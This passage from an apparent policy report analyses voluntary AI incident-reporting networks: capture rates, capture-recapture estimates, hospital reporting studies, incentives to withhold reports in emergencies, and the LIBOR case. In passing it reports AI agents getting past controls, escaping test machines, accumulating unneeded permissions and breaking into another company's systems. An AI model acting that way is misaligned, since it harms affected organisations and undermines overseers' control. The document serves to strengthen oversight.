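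An AI hub would probably lack the power to order fixes, but members could agree to answer its warnings. Each warning would go to a named person at every organisation that might have the problem, with a deadline for replying. That person would reply, saying whether the organisation had checked, what it found and when it would fix any problem. For a warning about test machines with live internet connections, a member might have two working days to check and reply. The hub would then send all members a list of the organisations that had missed the deadline. The list would name only those organisations, so it would not expose whoever sent the original report.

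The hub would also need an analyst to compare members' reports. If five members each report an agent that got past the same kind of control, separate investigations may find a different local cause each time. An analyst who reads all five reports could ask whether the control itself is at fault. To judge whether the problem is getting worse, the analyst would also need to know how many agent runs each member had, since twice as many incidents in ten times as many runs would be an improvement.

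## Measuring how much a network misses

If a network receives 50 reports in a year, its members may have had 200 incidents and reported a quarter of them. If it receives 100 reports the next year, incidents may have doubled, or members may have reported half of another 200. Incidents could even have fallen to 125, with members reporting 80 per cent of them. Nobody can tell from the number of reports alone whether members are failing more often or have become more candid.

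Hospitals have had this problem for decades. MDedge's *Most adverse events hospitals still go unreported* points out that one hospital might have 1,000 reports of errors and other harmful events in a month and another 50, without anyone knowing how many each had missed. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, note that raw counts of AI incidents mix together how much people use AI systems, how often that use causes harm, and how likely anyone is to notice and report it. For a network of developers, this amounts to:

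reports = agent runs × incidents per run × capture rate

The *capture rate* is the share of all incidents that reach the network. A hub can count its reports and ask members how many agents they ran, but the capture rate is much harder to measure because it depends on incidents that nobody reported. A hub also needs to know how quickly reports arrive and how much information they contain.

| Measure | Definition | How to estimate it |
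|---|---|---|
| Capture rate | Share of all incidents that reach the network | Find incidents some other way, then check how many the network already had |
| Timeliness | Length of each part of the disclosure lag | Take the median from the dates in members' reports |
| Completeness | Share of the required details that reports contain | Check each report against a fixed list, such as root cause and exact model version |

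Timeliness and completeness describe only the incidents a network knows about. A network could do well on both and still miss nearly everything.

### What hospitals missed

The best study for a hub to copy is *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG). It began with a random sample of 780 patients who left hospital in October 2008 and were covered by Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people. Coders and nurses screened the patients' records for signs of harm. Doctors reviewed the 420 cases that looked suspicious and identified 302 harmful events. The inspectors then asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems had captured each event.

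The hospitals gave information on 293 of the events, and their reporting systems had captured 40 of them, or 14 per cent. Staff had reported only two of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient. The true reporting rate may be somewhat higher, because some hospitals may have lost reports after two years or been reluctant to hand them over.

Misunderstanding seems to have been a bigger problem than concealment. Hospital administrators thought staff hadn't seen 62 per cent of all the events as reportable, often because nobody had made an obvious error or because the harm was a known side effect. Another 25 per cent were of a kind that staff usually reported but hadn't in that case. Administrators have a reason to prefer this explanation to concealment, but the pattern of reports supports them. Staff had reported every patient fall in the sample, and falls are a common focus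 of hospital safety work, but they had reported only one of 17 events related to catheters, which are a common source of harm. Inspectors interviewed administrators at 34 hospitals, none of which kept a list of events that staff had to report.

A network of AI developers will therefore probably receive reports mostly about the kinds of incident it names. Everyone recognises an agent breaking out of a test machine as an incident, just as they would a patient's fall. But engineers may regard it as normal when an agent gradually collects permissions it doesn't need, which makes this more like a catheter infection.

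Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater...*, found an even lower capture rate. They took 795 patient records from October 2004 at three large American hospitals and compared three ways of finding harm:

| Method | Events found | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Trained reviewers read the records | 354 | 90.1% |
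| A computer searched billing codes for signs of harm | 35 | 9% |
| Staff reported voluntarily | 4 | 1.0% |

The reviewers looked for "triggers", such as an abnormal test result or a dose of an antidote, and investigated whenever they found one. A doctor had to confirm each event. None of the four voluntary reports concerned a death or an event that required life-saving treatment, according to the breakdown in American Medical News (2011).

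The total of 393 is the sum of the three counts, which is correct only if no two methods found the same event. Any overlap would lower the total, but not below 354, so voluntary reporting captured about 1 per cent either way. Classen and colleagues chose hospitals with well-established safety programmes, so neglect of safety is unlikely to explain the low rate.

It isn't clear why this figure is so much lower than HHS OIG's. One possible reason is that HHS OIG described each event to hospitals and let them search specialised systems, such as infection logs, as well as general incident reports. A 2016 review by Hibbert, cited in *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool*, concluded that voluntary reporting finds about 4 per cent of the events that a trigger-based review finds, a figure between the other two.

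These studies measured whether staff reported incidents to their own hospital. In an AI network, the organisation must then report them to others. If a developer's engineers notice half of its incidents and the company reports 60 per cent of those, the capture rate is 30 per cent, and it would rise only to 50 per cent if the company reported every incident they noticed.

In hospitals, the first step was the weaker one even when the law required reports. *Few adverse events reported to state systems*, a news summary of another HHS OIG study, says that about 12 per cent of harmful events met state requirements for reporting, but hospitals reported only 1 per cent. Most of the events they should have reported had never appeared in their internal systems, so stronger legal protection for reports would have done little to get those events reported.

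HHS OIG later repeated its study with patients who left hospital in October 2018. Its report, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, counts an event found by any surveillance system as captured, so the result isn't comparable with the earlier 14 per cent. Hospitals captured 94 of 266 events (35 per cent) and missed 49 per cent, and the rest were unclear, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. Record reviews flagged 54 per cent of the captured events, and real-time patient monitoring flagged 40 per cent. Hospitals captured events mainly by looking for them, which suggests that AI developers will need to search their logs for incidents as well as encourage engineers to come forward.

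### How publicity inflates reports

A news story can multiply the number of reports even if nothing has become more dangerous. In 2007, the maker of a thyroid drug sold in New Zealand changed the look and inactive ingredients of its tablets, but not the active ingredient. According to *Thyroxine: Anatomy of a Health Scare* (Faasse, Cundy and Petrie, 2009), New Zealand's monitoring centre had received 14 reports of side effects from the drug in 30 years. In the 18 months after the change, amid heavy press and television coverage, it received roughly 1,400. Some patients may have had real trouble with the new tablets, but an increase of that size is hard to explain without the coverage.

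News coverage can increase reports of a problem even when the problem hasn't become more common. Suppose one person in 100,000 develops a certain illness in any given week. If 10 million people get a vaccine, about 100 of them will develop the illness within a week by coincidence. Perhaps five of them or their doctors would normally report it. If the news then links the illness to the vaccine, 60 might report it. Reports would rise twelvefold with no change in the number of illnesses. The American system for reporting vaccine side effects accepts reports whether or not anyone has shown that the vaccine was to blame, so its raw totals can't establish whether a vaccine caused an illness.

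Publicity would probably affect AI incident reports somewhat differently from reports of drug side effects. A headache after a pill may have nothing to do with the pill, but developers can usually tell from a log whether an agent broke into a server. If a news story prompts developers to search their old logs, most of what they find will be real, and the capture rate will improve. People could then mistake the rise in reports for agents becoming more dangerous, or a later fall, as attention fades, for agents becoming safer. A hub can partly avoid this by plotting incidents by the date they happened rather than the date they were reported.

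Researchers can also try to adjust incident counts for public attention. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), using Google search data to measure public interest and the popularity of deepfake software on a code-sharing site to measure use. The raw number of incidents surged in 2023, but in the adjusted figures the lasting increase starts in March 2022. Software popularity is a crude measure of how many deepfakes people make, so the exact month deserves little weight.

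### Estimating the incidents nobody reported

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a pond by catching some, marking them, putting them back and then catching a second batch. If 40 per cent of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about 40 per cent of all the fish. The same method, called *capture-recapture*, can estimate how many incidents a network has missed. The formula is

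N = n₁ · n₂ / m

where N is the estimated total, n₁ is the number of incidents the network logged, n₂ is the number an independent source found, and m is the number that appear in both.

Suppose the network logged 40 incidents, the independent source logged 30, and 12 appear in both. The estimated total is 40 × 30 / 12 = 100 incidents, so the network's estimated capture rate is 40 per cent. The two sources together contain 58 incidents: 28 only in the network, 18 only in the other source, and 12 in both. The other 42 of the estimated 100 are in neither.

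The capture rate is also m / n₂, or 12 out of 30. HHS OIG calculated its 14 per cent the same way, from 40 reported events out of the 293 that doctors had found. With only 30 incidents in the comparison, chance can shift the result a lot. Even if the independent source is a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 25 to 58 per cent.

The method assumes that the two sources are independent, meaning that an incident's appearance in one source makes it no more likely to appear in the second. This is often false, because incidents that are easy for one source to find are usually easy for the other too. The table shows an invented case with the same counts of 40, 30 and 12, but with 200 incidents in total.

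| | Real incidents | Network has | Other source has | Both have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to find | 40 | 20 | 22 | 11 |
| Hard to find | 160 | 20 | 8 | 1 |
| All | 200 | 40 | 30 | 12 |

The formula still gives 100 incidents and a capture rate of 40 per cent, but the network actually captured only 20 per cent. Both sources found mainly incidents that were easy to find, so their lists overlap a lot. This makes it look as if few incidents are left to find, so the estimated total is too low and the estimated capture rate is too high.

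If the hub can tell the two kinds apart, it can apply the formula to each separately. This gives 20 × 22 / 11 = 40 easy incidents and 20 × 8 / 1 = 160 hard ones, both of which are correct. But the second estimate relies on a single match, and one more match by chance would have halved it to 80. No version of the formula can count incidents that neither source could ever find, such as those whose logs a developer has already deleted.

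Some errors push the estimate the other way. If the hub has already removed identifying details from its reports, it may not recognise that two records describe the same incident. If it found only eight of the 12 matches, the estimated total would rise to 150 and the capture rate would fall to 27 per cent. The hub should therefore match records before removing those details. Both sources also need to count repeated behaviour, such as Anthropic's stray visa applications, in the same way.

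### Finding a second source

News coverage is a poor second source for a network of developers because it misses most failures inside laboratories, and the failures that do reach journalists are probably also the hardest to hide from the network. A sample of members' logs would be much better, provided that the hub chooses which logs to read. If members choose, they may pick logs in which they have already found and reported failures.

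However, random sampling would work less well for agent logs than for hospital records. Classen and colleagues found harm in about a third of admissions, so a few hundred records contained plenty of events. If one agent run in 10,000 involves an incident, a random sample of 1,000 runs has about a 10 per cent chance of containing any.

The hub could use triggers instead, as the hospital reviewers did. For an agent, these might include connecting to an address outside the test, using a password nobody gave it for the task, or trying another route after a control blocked it. Software would search all the logs for triggers, and people would read the runs it flagged. Reading a random sample of unflagged runs as well would help catch incidents the triggers don't cover, though the sample would have to be large to find rare ones.

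Triggers will miss some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents. The hub could therefore ask evaluation firms, cloud providers and affected organisations what they had seen. It could also plant a few harmless fake incidents in members' test systems, with senior managers' consent, and count how many the engineers notice and report. That would measure the capture rate directly, but only for the kinds of incident the hub faked.

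### What is known about AI incidents

Nobody appears to have published a capture rate for any network of AI developers. There is some evidence on timeliness and completeness from Manifold Security, a company that has compiled a ledger of incidents in which AI agents took harmful actions their operators didn't intend. By 30 October 2026 it held 59 publicly reported incidents, which had taken place between July 2025 and September 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* gives the main findings:

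- The median time from an agent's first action in an incident to disclosure was 70 days.
- Disclosures fully explained the root cause in 24 per cent of incidents, or about 14 of the 59.
- They gave the exact model and version in 12 per cent, or about seven.

Manifold sells software for monitoring AI agents (SiliconANGLE, *Manifold raises $8M to secure autonomous AI agents on enterprise endpoints*, 2026), so it benefits if companies worry about what they can't see. It also decided what counted as full disclosure. Still, the missing model versions are hard to dispute, and they matter a great deal because a company that uses the same developer's models can't tell from most of these disclosures whether it is running the one that failed.

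The 70-day figure probably understates the usual delay. An incident that began on 1 September could be in the ledger only if someone disclosed it within 59 days, so the slow disclosures from that month are still missing. The figure also combines all three parts of the disclosure lag.

The ledger can't provide a capture rate either, because it contains only incidents that became public. Even a perfect comparison with another public list, such as the roughly 30 incidents counted in TechRadar, would estimate only how many incidents had become public, and would leave out the ones developers had kept to themselves.

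The public AI incident databases have the same limitation, and the two best known, AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database, are not independent. Agarwal and Nene found that AIAAIC had submitted 25 of the AI Incident Database's entries. A capture-recapture estimate using both databases would find too many matches and so put the total number of incidents too low.

Abraham and colleagues checked the AI Incident Database against better data for one technology, self-driving cars. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days. From January 2019 to February 2025, the database recorded at most four self-driving incidents in any month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions in a month. The two monthly counts rose and fell almost independently, with a correlation of 0.12, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

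Abraham and colleagues then used each source to classify every month by the state of the risk, for example as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated". The two classifications agreed in 15.3 per cent of months, compared with the 9.7 per cent expected by chance. Part of the mismatch must come from scope, since the database includes some incidents outside California and some involving Tesla's driver-assistance system. Even so, someone relying on the database would have learned very little about whether self-driving cars were becoming more dangerous.

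The database was also slow, with an average delay of 170 days for self-driving incidents. A few very late entries can raise an average a lot, so a hub should publish medians. For deepfakes since 2021, the median delay was one day, probably because the harm is usually public from the start.

Even the number of entries can be misleading, because a single entry may cover one person or a large group. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The two from 2024 each described one person's suicide. Some of the 12 from 2025 covered large groups, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users, so together the 12 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. We can therefore infer almost nothing about how much the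 harm grew from the sixfold rise in entries. Mengesha and colleagues treat such totals as a minimum for the real number of cases.

### What a hub should publish

A hub could publish five figures each year without identifying any member:

- the number of own-failure reports, by the quarter in which the incident happened, alongside the total number of agent runs
- the estimated capture rate, with its margin of error and the numbers behind it (in the example above, 12 of 30)
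- the median number of days members took to detect an incident, to tell those affected and to tell the hub
- the share of final reports that give the root cause and the exact model version
- the share of reports that led at least one member to change something

The last figure matters because a network can record many incidents without preventing future ones. Of the 40 events that hospital staff reported in HHS OIG's first study, 28 were investigated and only five led to a policy change.

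With six members, the hub should publish one capture rate for the whole network and give each member its own rate privately. It should also use the same definition of an incident each year, because members could otherwise raise the capture rate by narrowing the definition to the incidents they already report. If the definition has to change, the hub can calculate one year's figures under both versions so readers can see how much of the difference comes from the new wording.

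## Why reporting weakens in an emergency

A capture rate measured in ordinary times is a poor guide to the rate in an emergency. An emergency here means a period when an incident threatens a member's business or many people outside it, and the member has to act before it knows what went wrong. Emergencies tend to produce more incidents, so a hub can receive more reports even while members report a smaller share of them.

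### Reporting costs more

A candid report may explain what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that this information could be as valuable to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as to somebody trying to prevent the next incident. Somebody is usually looking for such a document after a well-publicised incident, though probably not in a quiet month.

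In October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over recent safety incidents (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). According to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, the FTC wanted documents about security incidents and safeguards, and an unnamed source said it also planned to seek testimony from top executives. Eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI the day before. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the FTC's investigation also covers METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Outside evaluators may therefore also have reason to be careful about what they report.

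The subpoenas came after the incidents were public, so they don't show that a confidential report would start an investigation. But a developer's lawyers would have to assume that a similar subpoena could cover a report to a network, because the report is a document about a safety incident.

A leaked report can also lower a company's share price. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. If a leak took 1 per cent off the value of a $500 billion company, its owners would lose $5 billion, probably far more than membership of any network is worth to them.

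If reporting weakens because it becomes riskier for members, they should report fewer of their own failures once a lawsuit or investigation begins, but keep sharing jailbreaks, since that requires them to admit very little.

### The future counts for less

A member bears the burden of reporting now but gets most of the benefit later. A developer that might run out of money before the spring has little reason to care about warnings it would receive next year. If a member comes to think it has a 22 per cent chance of not surviving the year, the weight it gives to next year's benefits falls from 0.9 to about 0.7.

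A product launch can have a similar effect on a company that is in no danger. If managers' bonuses or a funding round depend on launching in three weeks, the company may wait until after the launch to file a report that might have delayed it.

An observer would see members stop reporting before a launch or a share sale and then send a batch of late reports. The dates in those reports would show that they had known about the incidents for some time. Members with no deadline of their own should keep reporting much as before.

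### A report starts to look like a confession

Developers' usual worry that a report will harm their reputation probably grows in an emergency, when customers and journalists want to know which company will be next.

When some members withhold minor reports, others can become more reluctant to file theirs, as a hypothetical example shows. In a normal month, a network receives ten reports, one of which describes a serious failure. Someone who learns only that a member filed a report would put the chance of a serious failure at 10 per cent. In an emergency, members hold back eight of the nine minor reports, so one of the two remaining reports is serious and the chance rises to 50 per cent. Filing even a minor report is now embarrassing, and the last member with a minor problem may keep quiet as well.

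In an emergency, members would probably stop reporting minor incidents first. They would also wait for someone else to admit a problem, so several reports might arrive within days of the first admission. There seems to be no good test of this among AI developers, and a cluster of reports could also form because members learned from the first one where to look.

### Lawyers control the written record

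The best evidence on what lawyers do after an incident comes from ordinary cyberattacks. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods conducted 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others. They found that outside lawyers often choose the investigators, define their work and control their contact with the company. A company has a better chance of keeping the findings out of court if a lawyer directs the investigation.

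None of the 23 lawyers in the study always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half told them not to by default. One investigator said lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5 per cent of cases. Many lawyers became more cautious after a 2020 ruling about the bank Capital One, which made them less confident that they could keep such reports confidential. One lawyer said that about three-quarters of their cases produced a written report before the ruling, and at most a quarter did afterwards.

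The worst failures were the least likely to end up in a written report. One lawyer said the findings are sometimes "so bad that you don't want to reduce that to writing". Lawyers were more willing to ask for a report when attackers had got past good security. Several lawyers kept recommendations out of reports because, if an investigator suggests nine improvements and the company makes three, the other six could become evidence against it after the next breach.

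A network might receive information as poor as what insurers have received about breaches. Insurers pay for much of the response to a breach and could use the details to help other customers, but lawyers almost never gave them anything in writing. Insurers joined phone calls instead, and some complained that the information was inaccurate or too thin to learn from.

Interviews can't establish how common these practices are, as Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge. Lawyers may also be overcautious, since most cyber incidents never lead to a lawsuit. Some interviewees suspected that firms specialising in breaches exaggerate the danger because it keeps them in charge. But *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026), a note by the law firm Debevoise, still describes a dilemma over whom to hire. An investigator that already knows the company's systems can work faster, but using the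 same firm before and after a breach can weaken the company's claim to confidentiality.

AI developers' lawyers may well be more cautious than the lawyers in the study, who mostly represented victims of attacks. A developer whose agent broke into someone else's systems is more likely to be the defendant.

If lawyers are the main obstacle, members will still send reports, but they will include only the facts, leave out causes and recommendations, and prefer to explain by phone. A hub could check this by comparing the share of reports that give a root cause during an emergency with the share before it.

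### The people who would write the report are busy

The Frontier Model Forum notes that a developer's technical, legal and security teams lead its response to an incident, often under severe time pressure. The same people have to write the network's reports. An engineer who has been trying to shut down an agent since 3 a.m. may have no objection to warning competitors but still not get round to it.

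Lack of staff time and fear of legal consequences reduce reporting in different ways. A company that fears a lawsuit can still share a jailbreak, but one whose security team is overworked may share nothing. If staff time is the problem, reports should also arrive soon after the team has contained the incident, even if the legal risk remains. Early reports will contain more mistakes, particularly if the network asks for a cause. The Forum warns that deadlines that assume a finished analysis can produce premature and unreliable reports.

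### One cause hits many members

Several members may use the same evaluation firm, cloud provider or piece of software. If it fails, they all have an incident in the same week, and the hub may receive reports from all of them at once or from none.

Members are more likely to stay silent, leaving the hub to learn about the problem from the news, if the incident embarrasses all of them. Each member has the same reasons to wait, and the usual threat of exclusion stops working because excluding every member would end the network.

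Even if members are willing to report, the hub may not be able to keep up. Suppose it has two analysts who can each read ten reports a day, and six members send 20 reports each on the same morning, many of them duplicates. The analysts need six days to read all 120, so a crucial detail in the last report could wait nearly a week. Warnings would then go out slowly even though members reported promptly.

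### The participation model in an emergency

In the simple participation model introduced earlier, a member reports if c ≤ p·δ·V, meaning that the cost of reporting is no more than the chance of being caught and excluded for not reporting, multiplied by the discounted value of staying in the network. The table starts with the original invented values, followed by values for a worsening emergency.

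| Situation | c | p | δ | V | p·δ·V | Does it report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary times | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 5 | 2.25 | Yes |
| Reporting costs more | 6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 5 | 2.25 | No |
| The future also counts for less | 6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.67 | 0.58 | No |
| Reporting costs more, but the network always catches silence | 6 | 1 | 0.9 | 5 | 4.5 | No |

A fall in δ greatly weakens the incentive to report because it has two effects. The member cares less about the next period, and V also shrinks, from 5 to 1.67, because it is the sum over all later periods. At δ = 0.58, the member wouldn't file even an ordinary report at a cost of 1. It would still report a jailbreak at a cost of 0.05, if somebody had time to write it up.

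The fall to 0.58 assumes the member expects the pressure to last. If it gives less weight only to the next period and expects normal conditions afterwards, V stays at 5 and the right side is 0.5 × 0.7 × 5 = 1.75. The member would then keep filing ordinary reports but withhold the serious one. A short crisis should therefore do less damage to routine reporting than a long one.

Better detection alone can't solve the problem. The member loses 6 by reporting but at most 4.5 by being excluded, even if the network is certain to catch it not reporting. With the original chance of detection, membership would have to be worth about 2.7 times as much in every period for the member to report.

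### What economists know about agreements under strain

Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, studied a similar problem among firms that keep prices high without a binding contract. Any one of them could cut its price slightly and take the whole market. What stops it is the threat that the others would then cut their prices too, and keep them low. A firm cheats if

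(N − 1)·Π > K

where N is the number of firms, Π is what each earns now by cooperating, and K is the future profit a cheat would lose.

Suppose five firms have an agreement under which each earns 10 in an ordinary year. A firm that cheated would take the whole market and gain the other four firms' profits, or 40, but it would lose 60 in future profits, so each firm cooperates. In a boom, each firm earns 20, and cheating would gain 80. The loss is still 60, because it falls in later years that will probably be ordinary, so cheating is now profitable. Agreements like this are hardest to keep when the immediate gain from breaking them is largest.

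The firms can save the agreement by asking less of each other. If they lower the price until each earns 15, a firm would gain only 60 by cheating, which isn't enough to make it worthwhile. But if they can only choose between full cooperation and none, the boom starts a price war. The equivalent in a reporting network would be for members to send a one-line warning when they won't send a full account of a failure.

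An earlier version of the paper, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), uses American railways in the 1880s as evidence. The railways between Chicago and New York ran a cartel, and its worst price wars were in 1881, 1884 and 1885. In those years they carried between 5.1 and 7.7 million bushels of wheat, compared with 2.2 to 4.1 million in the other four years from 1880 to 1886. Low freight rates during a price war could have attracted some of that wheat, but the competing route across the Great Lakes was also closed for longer on average in the price-war years, and the railways couldn't have caused that.

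The wider evidence is mixed. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames* found little sign of price wars in American manufacturing in either booms or recessions, though some of its results for industries with high profit margins fitted Rotemberg and Saloner's prediction.

The comparison with incident reporting is useful but loose. The firms in Rotemberg and Saloner's model can all see that demand is high before they set prices, so they can adjust together. In an AI emergency, only one developer may know that it has a serious failure to report, so the others don't know to ask less of it. A missing report may also never come to light, unlike a price cut, which becomes obvious quickly. Both differences make reporting harder to sustain than a cartel's prices.

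Rotemberg and Saloner also assume that a boom this year doesn't make a boom next year more likely, so it has no effect on the value of future cooperation. An AI emergency could lower that value by threatening a member's survival, or raise it by convincing everyone that they will badly need each other's warnings.

### What pushes members to report

An outside attacker who targets several developers gives them a reason to talk immediately. The member that reports is a victim, and the others may be able to tell it within hours what they have seen of the same attacker, but only if they know about the attack. If reporting does the member 6 units of harm but the replies prevent 5, the net harm is back down to 1 and the member reports. It may still leave out an embarrassing detail, such as the password that let the attacker in.

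Governments can also encourage reporting by threatening to replace a voluntary network with a legal duty, which gives developers that want to avoid the duty a reason to show that voluntary reporting works. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It notes that California officials said the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. By October, thirty countries had signed a statement calling for shared reporting of serious AI safety incidents, among other measures, and Singapore's prime minister had suggested a pilot (The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*). The United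 States and China had not signed.

The threat of a new law puts less pressure on each company than on the industry as a whole, because one developer's candour may do little to prevent the law and its competitors would share the benefit. A regulator has more influence if it can treat a candid company better than a secretive one. In Schwarcz and colleagues' interviews, one lawyer always cooperated with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, because clients had to deal with it on other matters. A state insurance regulator could usually get information because it could threaten to revoke a company's licence. But many lawyers thought it wasn't worth cooperating with the FTC, which they believed would either lack the staff to bring a case or punish the company however much it cooperated.

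A developer may also want customers and governments to see it as honest, especially if it sells itself as the safe choice. But a confidential report to five competitors earns no public credit, so a developer with this motive is more likely to publish a blog post than to report to the hub. It will be most eager to publish when the story makes it look good.

### When victims will speak first

Developers can't always keep an incident quiet. GovAI notes that the public has learned about recent AI incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators and the companies that agents broke into, as well as from the developers. A developer gains little by hiding an incident that somebody else is likely to reveal.

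Suppose reporting costs a member 6, as before, and outsiders have a chance q of discovering the incident anyway. If they do, the member bears the same cost of 6, plus another 4 because it looks as if it was hiding something. The cost of reporting compared with staying silent is then

c = 6 − q·(6 + 4) = 6 − 10q

The next table compares this with the right side of the participation condition, first with the normal weight on the future and then with the lower one. The 4 is invented, like the other values.

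| Chance that outsiders find out | c | Reports if δ is 0.9 (limit 2.25)? | Reports if δ is 0.7 (limit 0.58)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | No | No |
| 20% | 4 | No | No |
| 40% | 2 | Yes | No |
| 60% | 0 | Yes | Yes |

The member starts reporting when the chance of discovery reaches about 38 per cent in the first case and 54 per cent in the second. At 60 per cent, it would report even if it expected no benefit from the network.

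This assumes that outsiders would find out immediately. If they would not find out until the next period, a member that multiplies future losses by 0.7 reports only when the chance of discovery is at least about 77 per cent. A developer that only has to keep an incident secret until its shares go on sale may therefore not report it, even when it expects the truth to come out.

### Predictions

In most emergencies, then, reports of members' own failures should weaken unless outsiders are likely to find out or the member gets something back quickly. Past cases can test this and some narrower predictions:

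1. Members will keep sharing information about attackers for longer than they keep reporting their own failures. If both stop together, overworked staff are a more likely explanation than fear of lawsuits.
2. Developers will disclose incidents that reached another organisation sooner after noticing them than equally serious ones that stayed inside the laboratory.
3. Members facing a launch, a share sale or a threat to their survival will report later than members in the same emergency that have no such deadline.
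4. Reports during an emergency will explain causes less often than reports in ordinary times, and the gap will be widest where a lawsuit is likely.
5. When one cause hits many members, an outside attack will produce a rush of reports. A mistake they all made will produce silence until somebody reveals it, and then several admissions close together.
6. Regulators that reward candour will receive more than regulators that punish everyone alike.
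7. Public statements will hold up better than confidential reports to the hub when a company's main concern is its reputation.

It would cast serious doubt on the general prediction if members reported a larger share of their own serious failures during an emergency than in normal times, even though no outsider was likely to find out, no law required them to report, and reporting would bring them no immediate help.

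## What happened to voluntary reporting in past emergencies

Seven cases from banking, public health, aviation, hospitals and computer security give a rough test of these predictions. They were chosen because they are well documented, often as a result of an investigation or a public dispute. There is little reason to write about an emergency in which members kept reporting as usual, so these cases can't show how often voluntary reporting fails. Several also involved some legal or contractual duty to report.

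### LIBOR in the financial crisis

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was a benchmark interest rate that determined payments on loans and financial contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. Every day, each bank on a panel reported the rate at which it thought it could borrow from other banks. The US dollar panel had 16 banks. LIBOR's organisers dropped the four highest and four lowest figures and averaged the other eight. They also published every bank's own figure, so anyone could see which bank expected to pay the most.

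A slightly high figure attracted little attention until August 2007, when banks became reluctant to lend to one another and it began to look like a sign of trouble. The fullest account of what followed is the *Final Notice* (2012), in which the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, explained why it was fining Barclays. On 3 September 2007, Bloomberg reported that Barclays had submitted the highest figures in three currencies and asked what was wrong with the bank. Senior managers worried about the publicity, and less senior managers told the staff who submitted the rates to lower them.

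On 29 November, one of those staff wanted to submit 5.50 per cent for one-month dollar loans. Barclays saw a rate of 5.60 on offer in the market, but submitting 5.50 would have put it 0.2 percentage points above the next highest bank. A manager predicted an outcry, and Barclays submitted 5.30 instead.

An honest submission of 5.50 would have brought Barclays bad publicity without changing LIBOR that day. Its actual submission of 5.30 matched the highest from the other banks and was dropped from the calculation, and 5.50 would have been dropped too.

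In March 2008, after the investment bank Bear Stearns had to be rescued, managers at Barclays told staff to match the other banks' LIBOR figures. On 17 March Barclays cut its one-month figure by 0.23 percentage points and its 12-month figure by 0.46. Its earlier figures had been too high to count towards LIBOR, but the new ones fell in the middle of the range and helped to lower it.

Barclays understated its borrowing costs, but believed that other banks were understating theirs by more. The FCA, which replaced the FSA, found that managers at Bank of Scotland also ordered lower submissions to avoid looking weak, at least twice in September and October 2008. This fits the prediction that a report looks more like a confession once others start withholding theirs, because each bank that lowered its figure made the remaining honest ones stand out more.

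Private conversations with regulators were only somewhat more candid. Barclays later told a parliamentary committee about 13 communications with the FSA that might have alerted the regulator to the problem, but the bank had talked more readily about other banks' figures than about its own. In December 2007, an employee who submitted rates complained to his manager that the banks, including Barclays, were being "dishonest by definition". The compliance department contacted the FSA about other banks' low figures, but didn't mention that managers were overruling Barclays' own staff. In March 2008, the FSA asked what Barclays was paying for one-year funding. The employee who took the call meant to say 0.2 percentage points above LIBOR, but after speaking to a manager he said Barclays was paying exactly LIBOR.

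The frankest admission came on 17 April 2008, the day after the Wall Street Journal published an article questioning LIBOR, when a manager told the FSA that Barclays could be called guilty of "being part of the pack". This timing is what one would expect if members with the same embarrassing problem stay silent until somebody else reveals it.

The British Bankers' Association, which ran LIBOR, reviewed the system that summer and proposed looking for ways to spare banks the stigma of submitting a high figure. The banks said they were confident in their submissions and saw little merit in the proposals, and the association left the system unchanged. Barclays had contributed to the review without explaining what it had been doing, and it lowered its figures again after Lehman Brothers collapsed in September.

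The FSA fined Barclays £59.5 million, partly for this and partly for submitting rates that suited its own traders. In 2013 Britain began to regulate LIBOR submissions, and the organisers started waiting three months before publishing each bank's figures. Markets have since largely moved to benchmarks calculated from actual transactions instead of banks' estimates of their own health.

### The New York Clearing House

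New York's banks had the same fear in the nineteenth century and dealt with it better. The New York Clearing House, founded in 1854, was an association through which banks settled the cheques their customers wrote to one another. Each member could lose money if another failed, so they all had a reason to learn about each other's troubles.

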